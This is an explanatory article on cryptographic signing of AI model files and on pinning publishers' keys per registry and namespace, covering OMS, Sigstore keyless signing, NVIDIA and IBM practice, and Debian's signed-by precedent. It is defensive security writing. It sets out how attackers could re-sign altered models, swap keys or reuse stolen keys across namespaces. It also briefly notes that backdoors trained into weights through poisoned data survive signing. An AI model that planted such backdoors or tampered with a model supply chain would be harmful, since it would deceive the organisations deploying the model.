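# Pinning model publishers' signing keys to each registry, and re-approving them when they change

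## What does a signature on a model prove, and what is a pinned key?

Organisations usually download AI models from a registry, a service that stores and serves models, such as Hugging Face or NVIDIA's NGC catalogue. Some publishers sign their models so that downloaders can check where the files came from and whether anyone has altered them. Suppose a company has used one publisher's models for a year, all signed with the same key, and the next version arrives with a valid signature from a key the company has never seen. The publisher may have replaced an ageing key or lost the old one, or an intruder may have taken over the publisher's registry account, uploaded an altered model and signed it with a new key. The signature check passes in all of these cases, so the company still has to decide whether to load the model.

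### Keys, hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one. Anyone who has the correct hash can therefore use those 64 characters to check a hundred-gigabyte model.

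If the registry supplies both the file and its 64-character hash, an intruder at the registry can replace both. Signatures help because users can check any number of files, including ones that do not exist yet, with the same key. The publisher generates a key pair, which is two linked numbers. It keeps the private signing key $sk$ secret and publishes the public key $pk$. To sign a message $m$, the publisher computes a signature $\sigma = \text{Sign}(sk, m)$. Anyone can then run $\text{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which accepts only if $\sigma$ came from the matching signing key and $m$ has not changed. Working out $sk$ from $pk$ is infeasible, so publishing $pk$ does not expose $sk$.

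Public keys are hard to compare by eye, so people compare their fingerprints, which are short hashes of the keys. Two keys with the same fingerprint are, for practical purposes, the same key.

An accepted signature proves only that somebody able to use the signing key signed exactly these bytes. The consumer has to learn from another source whether that key belongs to the publisher, a contractor or a thief.

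### How OMS signs a model

A model usually consists of several files. The weights, which are the numbers that training produces, often fill several large files, and they come with a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), argues against signing each file separately, because the files can get out of sync and the consumer has to fetch and check many signatures. It recommends the OpenSSF (Open Source Security Foundation) Model Signing specification, or OMS, which covers all of a model's files with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, and the procedure works as follows.

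1. The signing program hashes every file. CoSAI describes variants by size: a single hash over the whole set is enough for a small model, separate hashes per file let the work run in parallel for a larger one, and the program can cut extremely large files into portions and hash each portion.
2. It writes the hashes into a manifest, a list that pairs each file with its hash, and puts the manifest into a canonical form so that the same files always give the same bytes. OMS encodes the list as an in-toto statement, in-toto being an existing format for claims about software. At this point the program can also compute a root hash, one digest that stands for the whole model.
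3. It signs the manifest. Manifest and signature go together into a wrapper called a Dead Simple Signing Envelope, which, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, avoids keeping them as two files.
4. It adds whatever a verifier will need, such as a certificate, and saves the result as a Sigstore bundle. Sigstore is an open-source signing project whose file format OMS borrows. The bundle is detached: it sits beside the model and leaves the model's own files untouched, so the method works for any model format.
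5. The consumer's program checks the signature on the manifest, extracts the expected hashes, recomputes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares the two sets.

If an attacker changes one number in a weight file, the file's hash changes and the comparison in the last step fails. If the attacker edits the manifest to match, its signature is no longer valid. The attacker's remaining option is to write a new manifest and sign it with a different key, and then every step succeeds.

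A consumer can use the manifest to verify only the files it needs, which is convenient when a registry offers the same model in several formats, but the result then covers only those files. An attacker can also add a file that the manifest does not list. CoSAI suggests that registries reject uploads with unlisted files, and consumers need to reject such files on their own machines too, because model folders sometimes contain code. CoSAI also recommends verifying twice, right after download and again just before loading the model into memory, because files can change on disk in between.

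### Whose key counts

With the OMS tools, a publisher can use a bare key pair, a certificate from a company's own certificate authority, or keyless signing, in which a short-lived certificate ties the signature to a login identity. OpenSSF's *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software package that implements the format, also supports hardware devices through the PKCS #11 interface. OpenSSF uses the same hashing scheme and signature format for all of these, so the choice of key has little effect on the procedure above, though it greatly affects what the consumer has to supply.

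In the examples that Maruseac and colleagues give, the command to verify a keyless signature takes an expected identity and the login provider that vouches for it, while the command for certificates takes a root certificate. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the software, describes the keyless inputs as the "claimed identity" and its provider. The user supplies the claim, and the software checks the signature against it. If the user copied the identity from the bundle that came with the model, the check would be circular, because an attacker's bundle contains the attacker's identity and would pass.

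NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has the user download the model and its detached signature from NGC, download NVIDIA's public certificate from an NGC web address, and then run the check. This catches damage in transit, and tampering by an intruder who can write to the model storage but can't change the certificate served at that address. But an intruder who controlled all of NGC could serve an altered model with a new signature and a matching certificate, and verification would succeed for a user who downloaded all three again. It would fail for a user who had kept the certificate from an earlier download and refused a different one.

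Model signing protects a consumer from a malicious or compromised distributor only if the consumer got the publisher's key by a route the distributor does not control, or got it before the compromise and kept it. CoSAI's paper therefore makes too strong a claim when it describes this risk as "completely eliminated" by signing. Elsewhere in the paper, CoSAI adds the missing condition that consumers should first authenticate the signer's identity against their organisation's deployment policy, and only then verify the integrity of the files. A valid signature is evidence of integrity, but it proves very little unless the policy specifies whose signature is required.

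### Key pins, digest pins and trust on first use

A key pin is such an entry. It is a stored rule that, for a given registry and a given namespace, only a named key or identity is acceptable. The namespace is the part of a registry that belongs to one publisher, usually the organisation name before the slash in a model's name. A pin might read: for models under `example-lab/` on Hugging Face, accept only signatures from the key with this fingerprint. Write $P(r, n)$ for the set of fingerprints that the consumer has approved for registry $r$ and namespace $n$, and $F(pk)$ for the fingerprint of the key on offer. The consumer admits a model only if

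$$\text{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) = \text{accept} \quad \text{and} \quad F(pk) \in P(r, n),$$

and the files on disk match the manifest $m$. For keyless signing the set holds identities in place of fingerprints. The company in the opening case has a signature that meets the left-hand condition and fails the right-hand one. Adding the new fingerprint to $P(r, n)$ is what re-approval amounts to.

A digest pin is a stored hash of one exact model version. Once recorded, it can be checked without a key, so it stays valid even if the publisher's key is later retired, lost or stolen. It can't help the company judge the next version, which will have a different hash. But if that version is signed with an unfamiliar key, the company can delay the upgrade while somebody investigates, and meanwhile keep running the old version and reinstall it on new machines from its digest pin.

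The table shows the result of each check when run separately. The first column assumes the user downloads the public key with the model each time.

| Event | Signature check, key fetched with the model | Key pin | Digest pin on the version in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody alters the files and leaves the signature alone | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Somebody alters the files, re-signs them and swaps the public key | Passes | Fails | Fails |
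| A thief signs a new, malicious version with the publisher's usual key | Passes | Passes | No match, as for any new version |
| The publisher changes its key and signs a new version | Passes | Fails | No match, as for any new version |
| The registry serves an old signed version as if it were the newest | Passes | Passes | No match, unless the consumer still keeps a pin for the old version |

A key pin gives the same result when an attacker re-signs a model as when the publisher honestly changes its key, and this causes most of the difficulty of running pins. The limit in the row about theft is just as important, because a pin detects a change of key but not misuse of the right one. A pin also doesn't stop a registry from offering an old version with known faults, since the old signature remains valid. To notice this, a consumer has to compare version numbers or dates.

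Ideally, the consumer gets the first fingerprint in the set from an independent source, such as the publisher's own website or a contract. The easier method is trust on first use, in which the consumer accepts the first key it sees without independent proof and refuses any other key from then on. SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote servers, commonly works this way. If the first download was genuine, the consumer can detect every later substitution of the key. But if an attacker was already in place, the consumer has pinned the attacker's key and will reject the real publisher's signature when it later appears.

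A year of uneventful use makes that second possibility less likely, though it does not rule it out. An attacker who had supplied the original key would have had to intercept and re-sign every release sent to this consumer since then, because a single genuine release would have triggered a key-change warning. The year is evidence that the releases kept coming from whoever supplied the first key, but it is not evidence about the new key.

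### What a valid signature leaves open

If the company confirms that the new key belongs to the publisher, it knows who released the files and that nobody has altered them since signing, but not whether the model is safe to use. CoSAI concedes that signing alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and the data.

The gap is wider for models than for ordinary programs, whose source code a reviewer can read. Google (2025) describes models as an "uninspectable collection of weights". A backdoor in a model is behaviour that somebody has trained into it, and it appears only when the input contains some trigger. In the file, the backdoor is stored as numbers like the rest of the model. If poisoned training data put a backdoor into the publisher's model, the publisher will sign the model in good faith and the signature will verify. Python's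 pickle format adds a cruder danger, because a pickle file can run code when a program opens it, whether or not the file is signed. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule that belongs in the deployment policy alongside the signature check.

A signature also doesn't detect tampering that happened before signing. CoSAI wants publishers to sign as early as possible because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. A common example is SolarWinds, a software company whose updates carried a backdoor to its customers in 2020. HiddenLayer, a security firm whose staff helped write the introduction to OMS, cites the case to show that signed files still need scanning, since the backdoored libraries had valid signatures. CoSAI cites it as an example of leaked signing keys, but HiddenLayer's reading better fits the usual account, in which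 intruders planted code in the build system and SolarWinds then signed the result as normal. A customer who had pinned SolarWinds' key would still have accepted the update, because it was signed with that key.

Descriptions of a model have the same limit. CoSAI sorts signed claims by their content. An integrity claim gives a model's digest, a provenance claim describes how the model was made, and a property claim attributes some quality to it, such as a benchmark score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A", and the signature proves only that identity A made the claim. If a publisher overstates a test score in a signed document, the consumer has proof of who overstated it. CoSAI says consumers who catch a false claim should trust that identity less in future. This works only if consumers can follow an identity from one key to the next. If they accept any new key without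 question, a publisher can escape a bad record by changing keys.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe that claims about training data, build environment and security scans are rarely bound cryptographically to the models they describe. They propose a gate that checks signed claims before a model enters a trusted environment. OMS reserves a section for annotations of this kind, but the section was not yet supported when Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format in June 2025. The signature they describe covers the list of files.

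Fine-tuning a model (training it further) or quantising it (storing its weights at lower precision to save memory) changes its files, so the original signature no longer matches. CoSAI expects whoever made the change to sign the result. A company that downloads a quantised copy from a third party is therefore relying on the third party's key, however well known the original model is, and has to pin that key under the third party's namespace.

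### What published standards ask for

CoSAI's paper gives the most detailed guidance for consumers. Consumers "must verify model attestations" at each phase of use, as close as possible to the moment of use, checking identity before integrity. Registries should verify signatures between upload and download. The paper also ranks organisations by maturity, from basic integrity, through signatures that link derived models to their parents, to automated policy decisions based on detailed signed claims. None of these levels covers what a consumer should do when a publisher's key changes.

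OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a checklist published by a security non-profit. Version 1.0 has 191 testable requirements in twelve chapters, and chapter C6 is titled "Supply Chain Security for Models". An appendix to an earlier draft, which survives in a partly Japanese edition as OWASP's *付録 D* ("Appendix D"), lists controls that include signed records of a third-party model's origin, a restriction to approved sources and internal registries, and signature checks on packages and their publishers. It also lists version pins for software dependencies and digest references for containers, which are packaged software environments. The appendix therefore covers pinning exact versions, but it has no item for pinning a publisher's key. It is weak evidence about the final wording of C6, because its numbering runs to chapter 14 and the finished standard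 has only twelve chapters.

The same inventory lists automated rotation of an organisation's own keys and secrets. If a publisher rotated its signing key this way, its consumers would regularly encounter a new key, and nothing in the inventory covers how they should handle it.

The rule that a consumer should pin a publisher's key for each registry and approve any replacement before use is a short inference from CoSAI's requirements. Neither CoSAI's paper nor the introduction to OMS states it, and the draft inventory does not list it. CoSAI requires a deployment policy that specifies whose signatures to accept. If the policy names a key, a model signed with any other key fails the policy until somebody edits it. CoSAI does not specify who may make that edit or what evidence they need.

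## Which model publishers sign, and what can a consumer pin?

A deployment policy can name a publisher's key only if the publisher signs its models, and most publishers don't. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues made the most thorough count in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which compares Hugging Face with three registries for ordinary software. On Hugging Face they counted signed commits, where a commit is one recorded change to a model's repository.

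| Registry | Unit counted | Signed in 2023 | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Image tags | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | Commits | About 0.06% | 23.9% |

The last row represents about 1,240 signed commits out of 2.02 million. Hugging Face could verify 296 of the signed ones. The sample excluded models with fewer than five commits and gated models, which users can download only after accepting terms. Gated models made up 0.9% of the total, but some well-known publishers gate theirs, so the study may have missed a few of the organisations most likely to sign.

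These figures are out of date. The researchers found about 560,000 models on the site, and Hugging Face now counts over 2 million. The count also predates OMS, and it would have missed OMS signatures anyway, because an OMS signature is an ordinary file in the repository and leaves the commit unsigned. Nobody seems to have published a newer count for models. For source code, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) reports signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits in a large archive. That figure probably overstates how often developers sign their commits, since GitHub adds its own signature to commits that people make through its website.

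Many users also run files that the original publisher never signed. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of files in GGUF, a format for quantised models that people run on their own machines. None of the repositories included a record of the build environment, so an outsider could not rebuild their files bit for bit from the published information alone. After supplying a compiler setting and the exact quantisation recipe, the researchers reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories on ordinary PC processors. But a consumer who has only the published information can't connect a quantised copy to a signed original. If whoever made the copy doesn't sign it either, the consumer can pin only its digest.

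### Why GPG signing stayed rare

Hugging Face's commit signatures use GPG, a free program for creating long-lived key pairs and signing data. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git, the version-control software the site uses, lets anyone put any name and email address on a commit, so the author line doesn't prove who made it. To prove authorship, a publisher creates a key with the account's email address, uploads the public half to the account and signs each commit. Hugging Face then labels the commit "Verified", or "Unverified" if it can't check the signature.

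Consumers gained very little from these signatures. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, and its engineers declined to give the researchers access. Without the key, a downloader can't verify the signature or record the key's fingerprint, and has to rely on the label. The label means that Hugging Face matched the signature to a key registered on the user's account. An intruder who takes over the account can register another key and get the same label, so the downloader gets no warning.

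A publisher can get around this by posting its GPG key on its own website. Consumers can then pin the key's fingerprint and check commits on their own machines. A valid signature on the version in use covers all of its files, because each git commit refers to a snapshot of the whole repository, although the signer may never have looked at earlier unsigned changes. Schorlemmer and colleagues describe a commit signature slightly too narrowly, as covering only the changes in that commit.

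Google attributes weak adoption to the average developer not wanting to manage keys and replace them after a compromise. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), a Google Cloud article, likewise uses GPG keys to argue that developers ignore security measures that are hard to use. The registry data partly support this explanation. Expired, missing, revoked or otherwise bad keys caused over 99% of the failed signatures on Maven Central and PyPI in 2023. The researchers found no invalid signatures on Docker Hub, where a dedicated tool handles the keys.

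Docker Hub's users signed only 1.0% of their image tags, while Maven Central reached 97.1%, even with awkward GPG keys, because it has required signatures since 2005. In 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and signing fell. The SolarWinds attack had no clear effect on any of the registries tested. Easier tools seem to make signatures better, and rules make them more common. The comparison is correlational and assumes that the registries' users are otherwise alike, but the gap between Maven Central and Docker Hub is hard to explain by anything except the rule. Hugging Face had no policy on signing during the study, so a more convenient way to sign would probably not have increased signing much by itself.

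Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that maintainers who sign once tend to keep signing. An unsigned release from a publisher that normally signs is therefore suspicious. An attacker who can't forge a signature may delete it instead, so the rule for a pinned namespace has to reject unsigned models as well as models signed with the wrong key.

### What a pin can name

OMS has given large publishers a second way to sign, and a few now use it. NVIDIA signs its own models on NGC, and IBM signs its Granite models. In *Securing AI supply chains* (2025), Cohere announced signatures on all its Command models on Hugging Face. The announcement's summary doesn't specify the signing method, but a consumer can find it in the signature file. According to Red Hat, the file contains a public key or a chain of certificates for the traditional methods, and a certificate with a log entry for keyless signing.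 The consumer should then confirm the key or identity with Cohere through another channel, since an attacker could have supplied the file.

The method determines what the consumer can pin, and so which changes the consumer will notice.

| What the consumer pins | Changes that set off an alarm | Changes that pass silently |
|---|---|---|
| A bare public key | Any new key, planned or hostile | Theft of the key; new staff or owners who use the same key |
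| The publisher's own certificate | A new key; sometimes a mere renewal | Theft of the key |
| The authority that issued the certificate | A move to another authority | Any new key that the authority certifies, including one it certifies by mistake |
| A keyless identity and its login provider | A changed email address, repository, workflow or provider | A new key at every signature; a stolen login; new people with access to the account |

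A bare key is the simplest thing a consumer can pin. In Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, the consumer passes a public key file to the verification command, which checks the signature against it. The file contains no name or expiry date, so the consumer has to record separately whose key it is, and the pin works until somebody removes it.

A certificate is a signed document that ties a public key to a name and to a start and end date. The signer may be an outside certificate authority, the company's internal one, or the key's own holder, in which case the certificate is self-signed. Publishers renew certificates before they expire, sometimes with the same key. A consumer who pinned the fingerprint of the whole certificate will then get an alarm even though the key hasn't changed. Pinning the fingerprint of the public key instead avoids this.

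Pinning the authority interrupts consumers least. The publisher can replace its signing key every month, and consumers don't have to approve the new keys as long as the same authority certifies each one. But the consumer has delegated all of those approvals to the authority. If the authority belongs to the publisher and issues certificates only to the team that releases models, the consumer is trusting one organisation's procedures. If it is a commercial authority, a signature from any customer with a suitable certificate might pass. The command that Maruseac and colleagues give for this case takes a root certificate, which belongs to the authority at the top of the chain, but doesn't accept the publisher's name. The consumer has to check the name in the signing certificate separately.

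### NVIDIA's certificate

The largest deployment so far uses certificates. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs each version just before publication, and the catalogue shows a "Signed" badge. The article's example is a page for Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature there identifies NVIDIA as the publisher of that copy, so a pin on it can't be used to check a copy that Meta releases elsewhere.

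NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate from NGC along with the model. Downloading the certificate once and keeping it amounts to trust on first use.

Companies usually automate such steps, and an automated pipeline often starts on a clean machine that keeps nothing from the previous run. If the script fetches the certificate each time, every run is a first use, and the pipeline rebuilds the key pin's approved set $P(r, n)$ from whatever registry $r$ serves at that moment. An intruder who controls NGC can therefore replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the pipeline will report success. It would also report success after a legitimate key change, so nobody at the company would be alerted to either the attack or the key change.

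To pin the certificate, someone at the company downloads it once, confirms its fingerprint with NVIDIA by another route, such as a support contract, and saves the file with the company's own configuration. The pipeline then uses the saved file and skips the download, so a replacement certificate on NGC no longer affects the check. A separate scheduled job can compare the saved certificate with the one NGC serves, so that the company learns of a change before the next model arrives, as long as the job reports the difference without overwriting the saved file.

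NVIDIA recommends checking the downloaded verification software against an expected SHA-256 hash to guard against tampering. It gives no expected hash for the certificate, which needs one just as much.

What happens when NVIDIA changes its signing key depends on what the saved certificate file contains. The file passed to `--certificate_chain` could hold an authority's certificate or the signing certificate itself. If it holds the authority's, NVIDIA can certify a new signing key and the pipeline will accept it without warning. If it holds a self-signed signing certificate, models signed with the next key will fail verification. A consumer can find out which case applies before the key changes by comparing the saved file with the certificate in a model's signature file.

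A consumer also needs somewhere to run the check. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, cites NVIDIA's signatures as real adoption by a publisher but says enforcement during download is still manual. He works on KServe, a platform that runs models on clusters of servers. When KServe starts a copy of a model from ordinary cloud storage or Hugging Face, one component downloads the files after the cluster has made its admission checks, so those checks never cover the files' contents. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that verifies signatures inside the cluster, though Kliukovkin notes that it works only on workloads an operator has labelled for it and can't check a digest pin. He has proposed putting both signature and digest checks into the downloading component. Hashing files of up to 140 gigabytes could slow delivery.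 In his measurements, hashing them during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%.

### Keyless signing step by step

Sigstore and Google both recommend keyless signing as the default for models, and *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explores Sigstore as an answer to supply-chain risks in open models. These sources are not independent, because Mihai Maruseac of Google co-wrote *Position* and the introduction to OMS, and was an editor of CoSAI's paper. The case for keyless signing therefore has to rest on how the method works.

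1. The person or automated job that wants to sign logs in to a provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a login token. This is a short-lived statement, signed by the provider, that identifies who logged in. The format is called OpenID Connect, or OIDC.
2. The signing software creates a fresh key pair. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the identity and the provider. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, usually about ten minutes.
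4. The software signs the model's manifest and discards the private key.
5. The software records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public transparency log to which Sigstore can add entries but from which it can't remove them unnoticed. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log, and the software saves the proof with the signature.
6. The consumer's program checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the signature is in the log, and that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. It compares the identity and provider in the certificate with the ones the consumer expects, and then checks the files.

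Let the certificate contain a public key $pk$, an identity $i$ and a provider $o$, and let it be valid from time $t_0$ to $t_1$. If the recorded signing time is $t$, the consumer admits the model only if

$$\text{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) = \text{accept}, \quad t_0 \le t \le t_1, \quad (i, o) \in P(r, n),$$

along with the checks on Fulcio's certificate, the log proof and the files. The key appears only in the first condition, so there is no point in pinning it. It will be different next time. The condition on time explains why a signature can still verify years after its ten-minute certificate has expired.

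The log helps to catch misuse of an identity, because anyone who signs a model as `releases@example-lab.com` leaves a public entry that the real publisher can find. Somebody has to look for it, and OpenSSF advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. The log doesn't quite rule out showing different users different models, although Google claims it does. An attacker with a stolen login could sign two versions, log both and send them to different customers, and both would verify. The log would then hold two entries where the publisher expected one, so a publisher who monitors it would have a good chance of noticing.

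### Pinning an identity

A consumer of keyless signatures has to pin both the signer's identity and the login service that vouches for it. For the Granite models, IBM's published command specifies the identity `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and IBM's own login service. The same email address vouched for by another service should not match the pin, because the consumer would be relying on that service to have checked who owns the address.

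The address looks like a team account, so staff can come and go without consumers noticing, but anyone IBM's login service admits to the account can sign a Granite model. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes. The address contains the word "Preview" and may well be temporary, so consumers who pin it should expect to re-approve a new one. IBM writes the address in lower case in its explanation and with capitals in its command. A program that compares the text exactly would reject one of the two, and false alarms like this can teach people to ignore alarms.

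When an automated job does the signing, the identity is usually a workflow, a file in a source-code repository that lists the steps a service such as GitHub Actions should run. The certificate contains the repository, the path of the workflow file, and the branch or tag it ran from. Renaming the file, moving the repository to another organisation or switching from GitHub to GitLab changes the identity, so it no longer matches the pin. If a publisher signs from a new version tag at each release, an exact match fails every time, so the consumer needs a rule that fixes the repository and workflow but lets the tag vary.

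A check against a pinned workflow identity still passes when someone changes what the workflow does. A new employee with permission to edit the file, or an intruder with that employee's password, can make the workflow sign something else under the same identity. PyPI's *Security model*, written for a related use of login tokens, warns that a weakness in a workflow can be equivalent to a stolen credential. Keyless signing removes the long-lived key that a thief could copy and use for years, but publishers now have to protect the login account and the workflow as they once protected the key.

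A consumer also has to consider who runs the login provider. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that automatically signed models when publishers uploaded them. Kaggle acted as the login provider, and each certificate carried the uploader's Kaggle identity. This takes almost no effort from publishers and would let a consumer pin an account name. However, an intruder who controlled Kaggle's login system could sign as any publisher on the hub. So the signature would protect against later tampering with the stored files, but hardly against a compromise of the registry itself, which is one of the main reasons to have a pin.

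### Private Sigstore for internal registries

A company that doesn't want a public log to show outsiders who signed its internal files and when can run its own copy of Sigstore. GitLab's *Sign artifacts and container images with self-hosted Sigstore* lists the required services: Fulcio, Rekor and a Certificate Transparency log, which records the certificates that Fulcio issues. The guide uses Cosign, Sigstore's tool for container images, and Cosign rejects certificates without proof of an entry in the Certificate Transparency log. Administrators also have to put the instance's trust files, which include the certificates and keys for checking its services, on every machine that signs or verifies.

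Those trust files are also a pin, because a keyless check against a private instance is only as reliable as the consumer's copy of the instance's root certificate. A pipeline that downloaded the root again on every run would repeat the mistake described for NVIDIA's certificate. The newer version of the signing software described in Sigstore's *model transparency* has a `trust-instance` command for setting up this initial trust. Replacing the instance's root later is a bigger change than replacing an email address because it affects every identity at once.

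An internal registry can use such an instance to keep the number of pins manageable. One import job checks each outside model against its publisher's pin, then signs the accepted copy with the job's own identity. The company's other servers pin only that identity, so only the import job needs updating when NVIDIA or IBM changes how it signs. The job can sign without a person's login because a Kubernetes cluster can issue tokens to the programs it runs. For that reason, the setup guide from SUSE, a Linux company, treats a dedicated login provider as optional.

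This concentrates trust in the import job and in the people who run the instance. An administrator who controls Fulcio can issue a certificate for any internal identity. The certificate would appear in the log, unless the same administrator controls the log and nobody else keeps a copy. A company that relies on the log to check its administrators should have a different team store copies of it.

### Hugging Face uploads without stored tokens

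In June 2026 Hugging Face introduced a feature that looks a lot like keyless signing. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced that automated jobs run by continuous integration (CI) services could upload models without a stored access token, which is usually named `HF_TOKEN`. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* describes how this works.

1. The publisher registers a trusted job in the settings of its Hugging Face repository, for instance the workflow `publish.yml` on the main branch of a certain GitHub repository.
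2. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a login token that describes the repository, branch and workflow.
3. The job sends this token to Hugging Face, which checks GitHub's signature on it and compares the details with the registered ones. They have to match exactly.
4. Hugging Face returns an access token that lasts one hour and can write to that one repository.
5. The job uploads the model, and Hugging Face attributes the upload to a system user marked "[OIDC]", with a reference to the provider and job.

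The first half resembles keyless signing because both use the same kind of login token. But here the job exchanges the token for permission to upload. The process creates no signature over the model's files, and no certificate or log proof that a downloader could check. The site shows an "[OIDC]" attribution, but it contains nothing a consumer can pin. It is Hugging Face's own record, and an intruder who controlled Hugging Face could write the same thing.

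It still makes some attacks harder. A stored access token works until somebody revokes it, so a thief may have months to use it. A stolen one-hour token soon expires and gives access to only one repository. The protection is weaker if the publisher registers only the repository name, because any workflow in that repository can then upload. Hugging Face recommends adding the branch or workflow. A consumer benefits only indirectly and cannot check the publisher's settings.

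Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, describes trusted publishing and signed build records as separate technologies that work well together because both use OIDC. Model publishers can also combine them. A job that can obtain a login token for the upload can request another for Sigstore, sign the model and upload the signature file beside it. Consumers could then pin the repository and workflow that produced the model and check them on their own machines, even if someone had tampered with Hugging Face's records.

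## Why trust each key for one registry only, and what does that stop?

A company that pins several publishers' keys has to record where each key is valid, as well as which keys it accepts. The easiest arrangement is a global list, where the pipeline admits a model from anywhere if it is signed with any key on the list. Every publisher on the list can then sign for all the others. Suppose a thief steals the signing key of a small start-up whose model the company tried once. If the thief can also write to a well-known lab's namespace, they can upload an altered copy of the lab's model, sign it with the start-up's key and pass the check.

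A binding table prevents this by storing each key with the registry and namespace where it counts.

| Registry | Namespace | Accepted key (start of fingerprint) |
|---|---|---|
| Public hub | `example-lab/` | `4f1c…` |
| Public hub | `small-startup/` | `a92e…` |
| Internal registry | `vision-team/` | `07bd…` |

The pipeline looks up the row for the place it is downloading from and accepts only the key in that row. In the earlier notation, a global list uses the same set of fingerprints for every $P(r, n)$, and a per-registry list uses one set for all namespaces at $r$. A binding table can hold a different set for each pair $(r, n)$.

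### How many combinations each rule accepts

A company might download models from eight publishers on a public hub and from four of its own teams on an internal registry. Each publisher or team has one key and one namespace, so only 12 combinations of key and namespace are correct. A global list accepts any of the 12 keys in any of the 12 namespaces, for a total of $12 \times 12 = 144$ combinations. Separate lists for the two registries accept $8 \times 8 + 4 \times 4 = 80$, while a binding table accepts only the 12 correct ones.

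| Rule | Combinations accepted | Incorrect combinations | Namespaces open to a stolen hub key | Namespaces open to a stolen internal key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global list | 144 | 132 | 12 | 12 |
| List per registry | 80 | 68 | 8 | 4 |
| Binding table | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Separate lists are worth having because they stop a hub publisher from signing as one of the company's own teams. But they are too coarse for a hub that many publishers share. Of the 68 incorrect combinations that remain, 56 are on the hub, where eight unrelated organisations can still sign for one another. The problem grows as the company uses more hub publishers. With $a$ hub publishers and $b$ internal teams, a single shared list accepts $(a+b)^2$ combinations, separate lists accept $a^2+b^2$, and a binding table accepts $a+b$. With 100 hub publishers and the same four internal teams, separate lists would reduce the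 total only from 10,816 to 10,016, while a binding table would accept 104.

These counts don't measure the probability of an attack. To exploit an incorrect combination, an attacker needs both a stolen key and a way to put files in somebody else's namespace. But someone who breaks into the hub itself may be able to write to all eight namespaces, and one stolen hub key would then be enough to attack all of them under either kind of list.

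Pinning is even less precise when the registry does the signing. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of package registries, points out that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, signs with its own key. Pinning that key triggers an alert only when npm replaces it, not when the publisher changes. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that users of such a registry also can't detect malicious changes made while the registry is handling the package.

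The company's own download script has to do the lookup, because a bare public key doesn't specify a namespace. The script should choose the row by the address it downloads from, not by a publisher name in the model's files, because an attacker could write in whichever name goes with the stolen key. The script should also reject any namespace without a row. If it fell back to a global list, any key on that list would be accepted wherever somebody forgot to add a row.

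Publishers can undo the separation by using one key at two registries. Suppose a team signs experimental models on the internal registry and finished ones on the public hub with the same key. The table then has two rows with the same fingerprint, and anyone who steals the key can sign in both places. Even without the key, someone with write access to the team's hub namespace could copy an experimental model and its signature there, and the check would pass. McCann (2026) similarly notes in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* that when a publisher uploads one Sigstore-signed file to two registries, the signatures are identical, so they can't show which registry supplied the file. Using a separate key for each registry solves both problems, and a publisher that signs keylessly can use a separate workflow for each. Consumers can find reused keys by searching their tables for duplicate fingerprints.

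### How Debian moved away from a global list

Debian, a Linux distribution, took about ten years to move away from a global list of trusted keys. Its package manager, APT, installs software from repositories that belong to Debian or to outside organisations. Each repository has a signed Release file that leads to the hashes of its packages, much as an OMS manifest covers a model's files. APT used to keep all accepted keys in a shared keyring, which users added to with `apt-key`. Debian Wiki's *Instructions for using a third-party repository* explains that once a user adds an outside organisation's key to the shared keyring, the system may accept that organisation's signatures for other repositories too, including Debian's own.

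In *implement Signed-By option for sources.list*, Kalnischkies (2015) added a way to tie a key to one repository. The user sets `signed-by` in the repository's entry to a keyring file or a key's full fingerprint, and APT then accepts no other key for that repository. Kalnischkies described the option as "Not immensely useful from a security perspective all by itself". He expected it to help users who had also restricted what a repository could install, because someone who stole that repository's key couldn't use it to attack a less restricted repository.

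The option was also voluntary. If an entry had no `signed-by` line, APT still accepted every key in the shared keyring for that repository. An outside organisation's key could therefore endanger Debian's own repositories while it stayed in the shared keyring, even if the organisation's own entry had the line. This is why Debian Wiki tells users to point the option at a separate file. If they gave a fingerprint, they would also have to put the key in the shared keyring, and other repositories would lose the protection.

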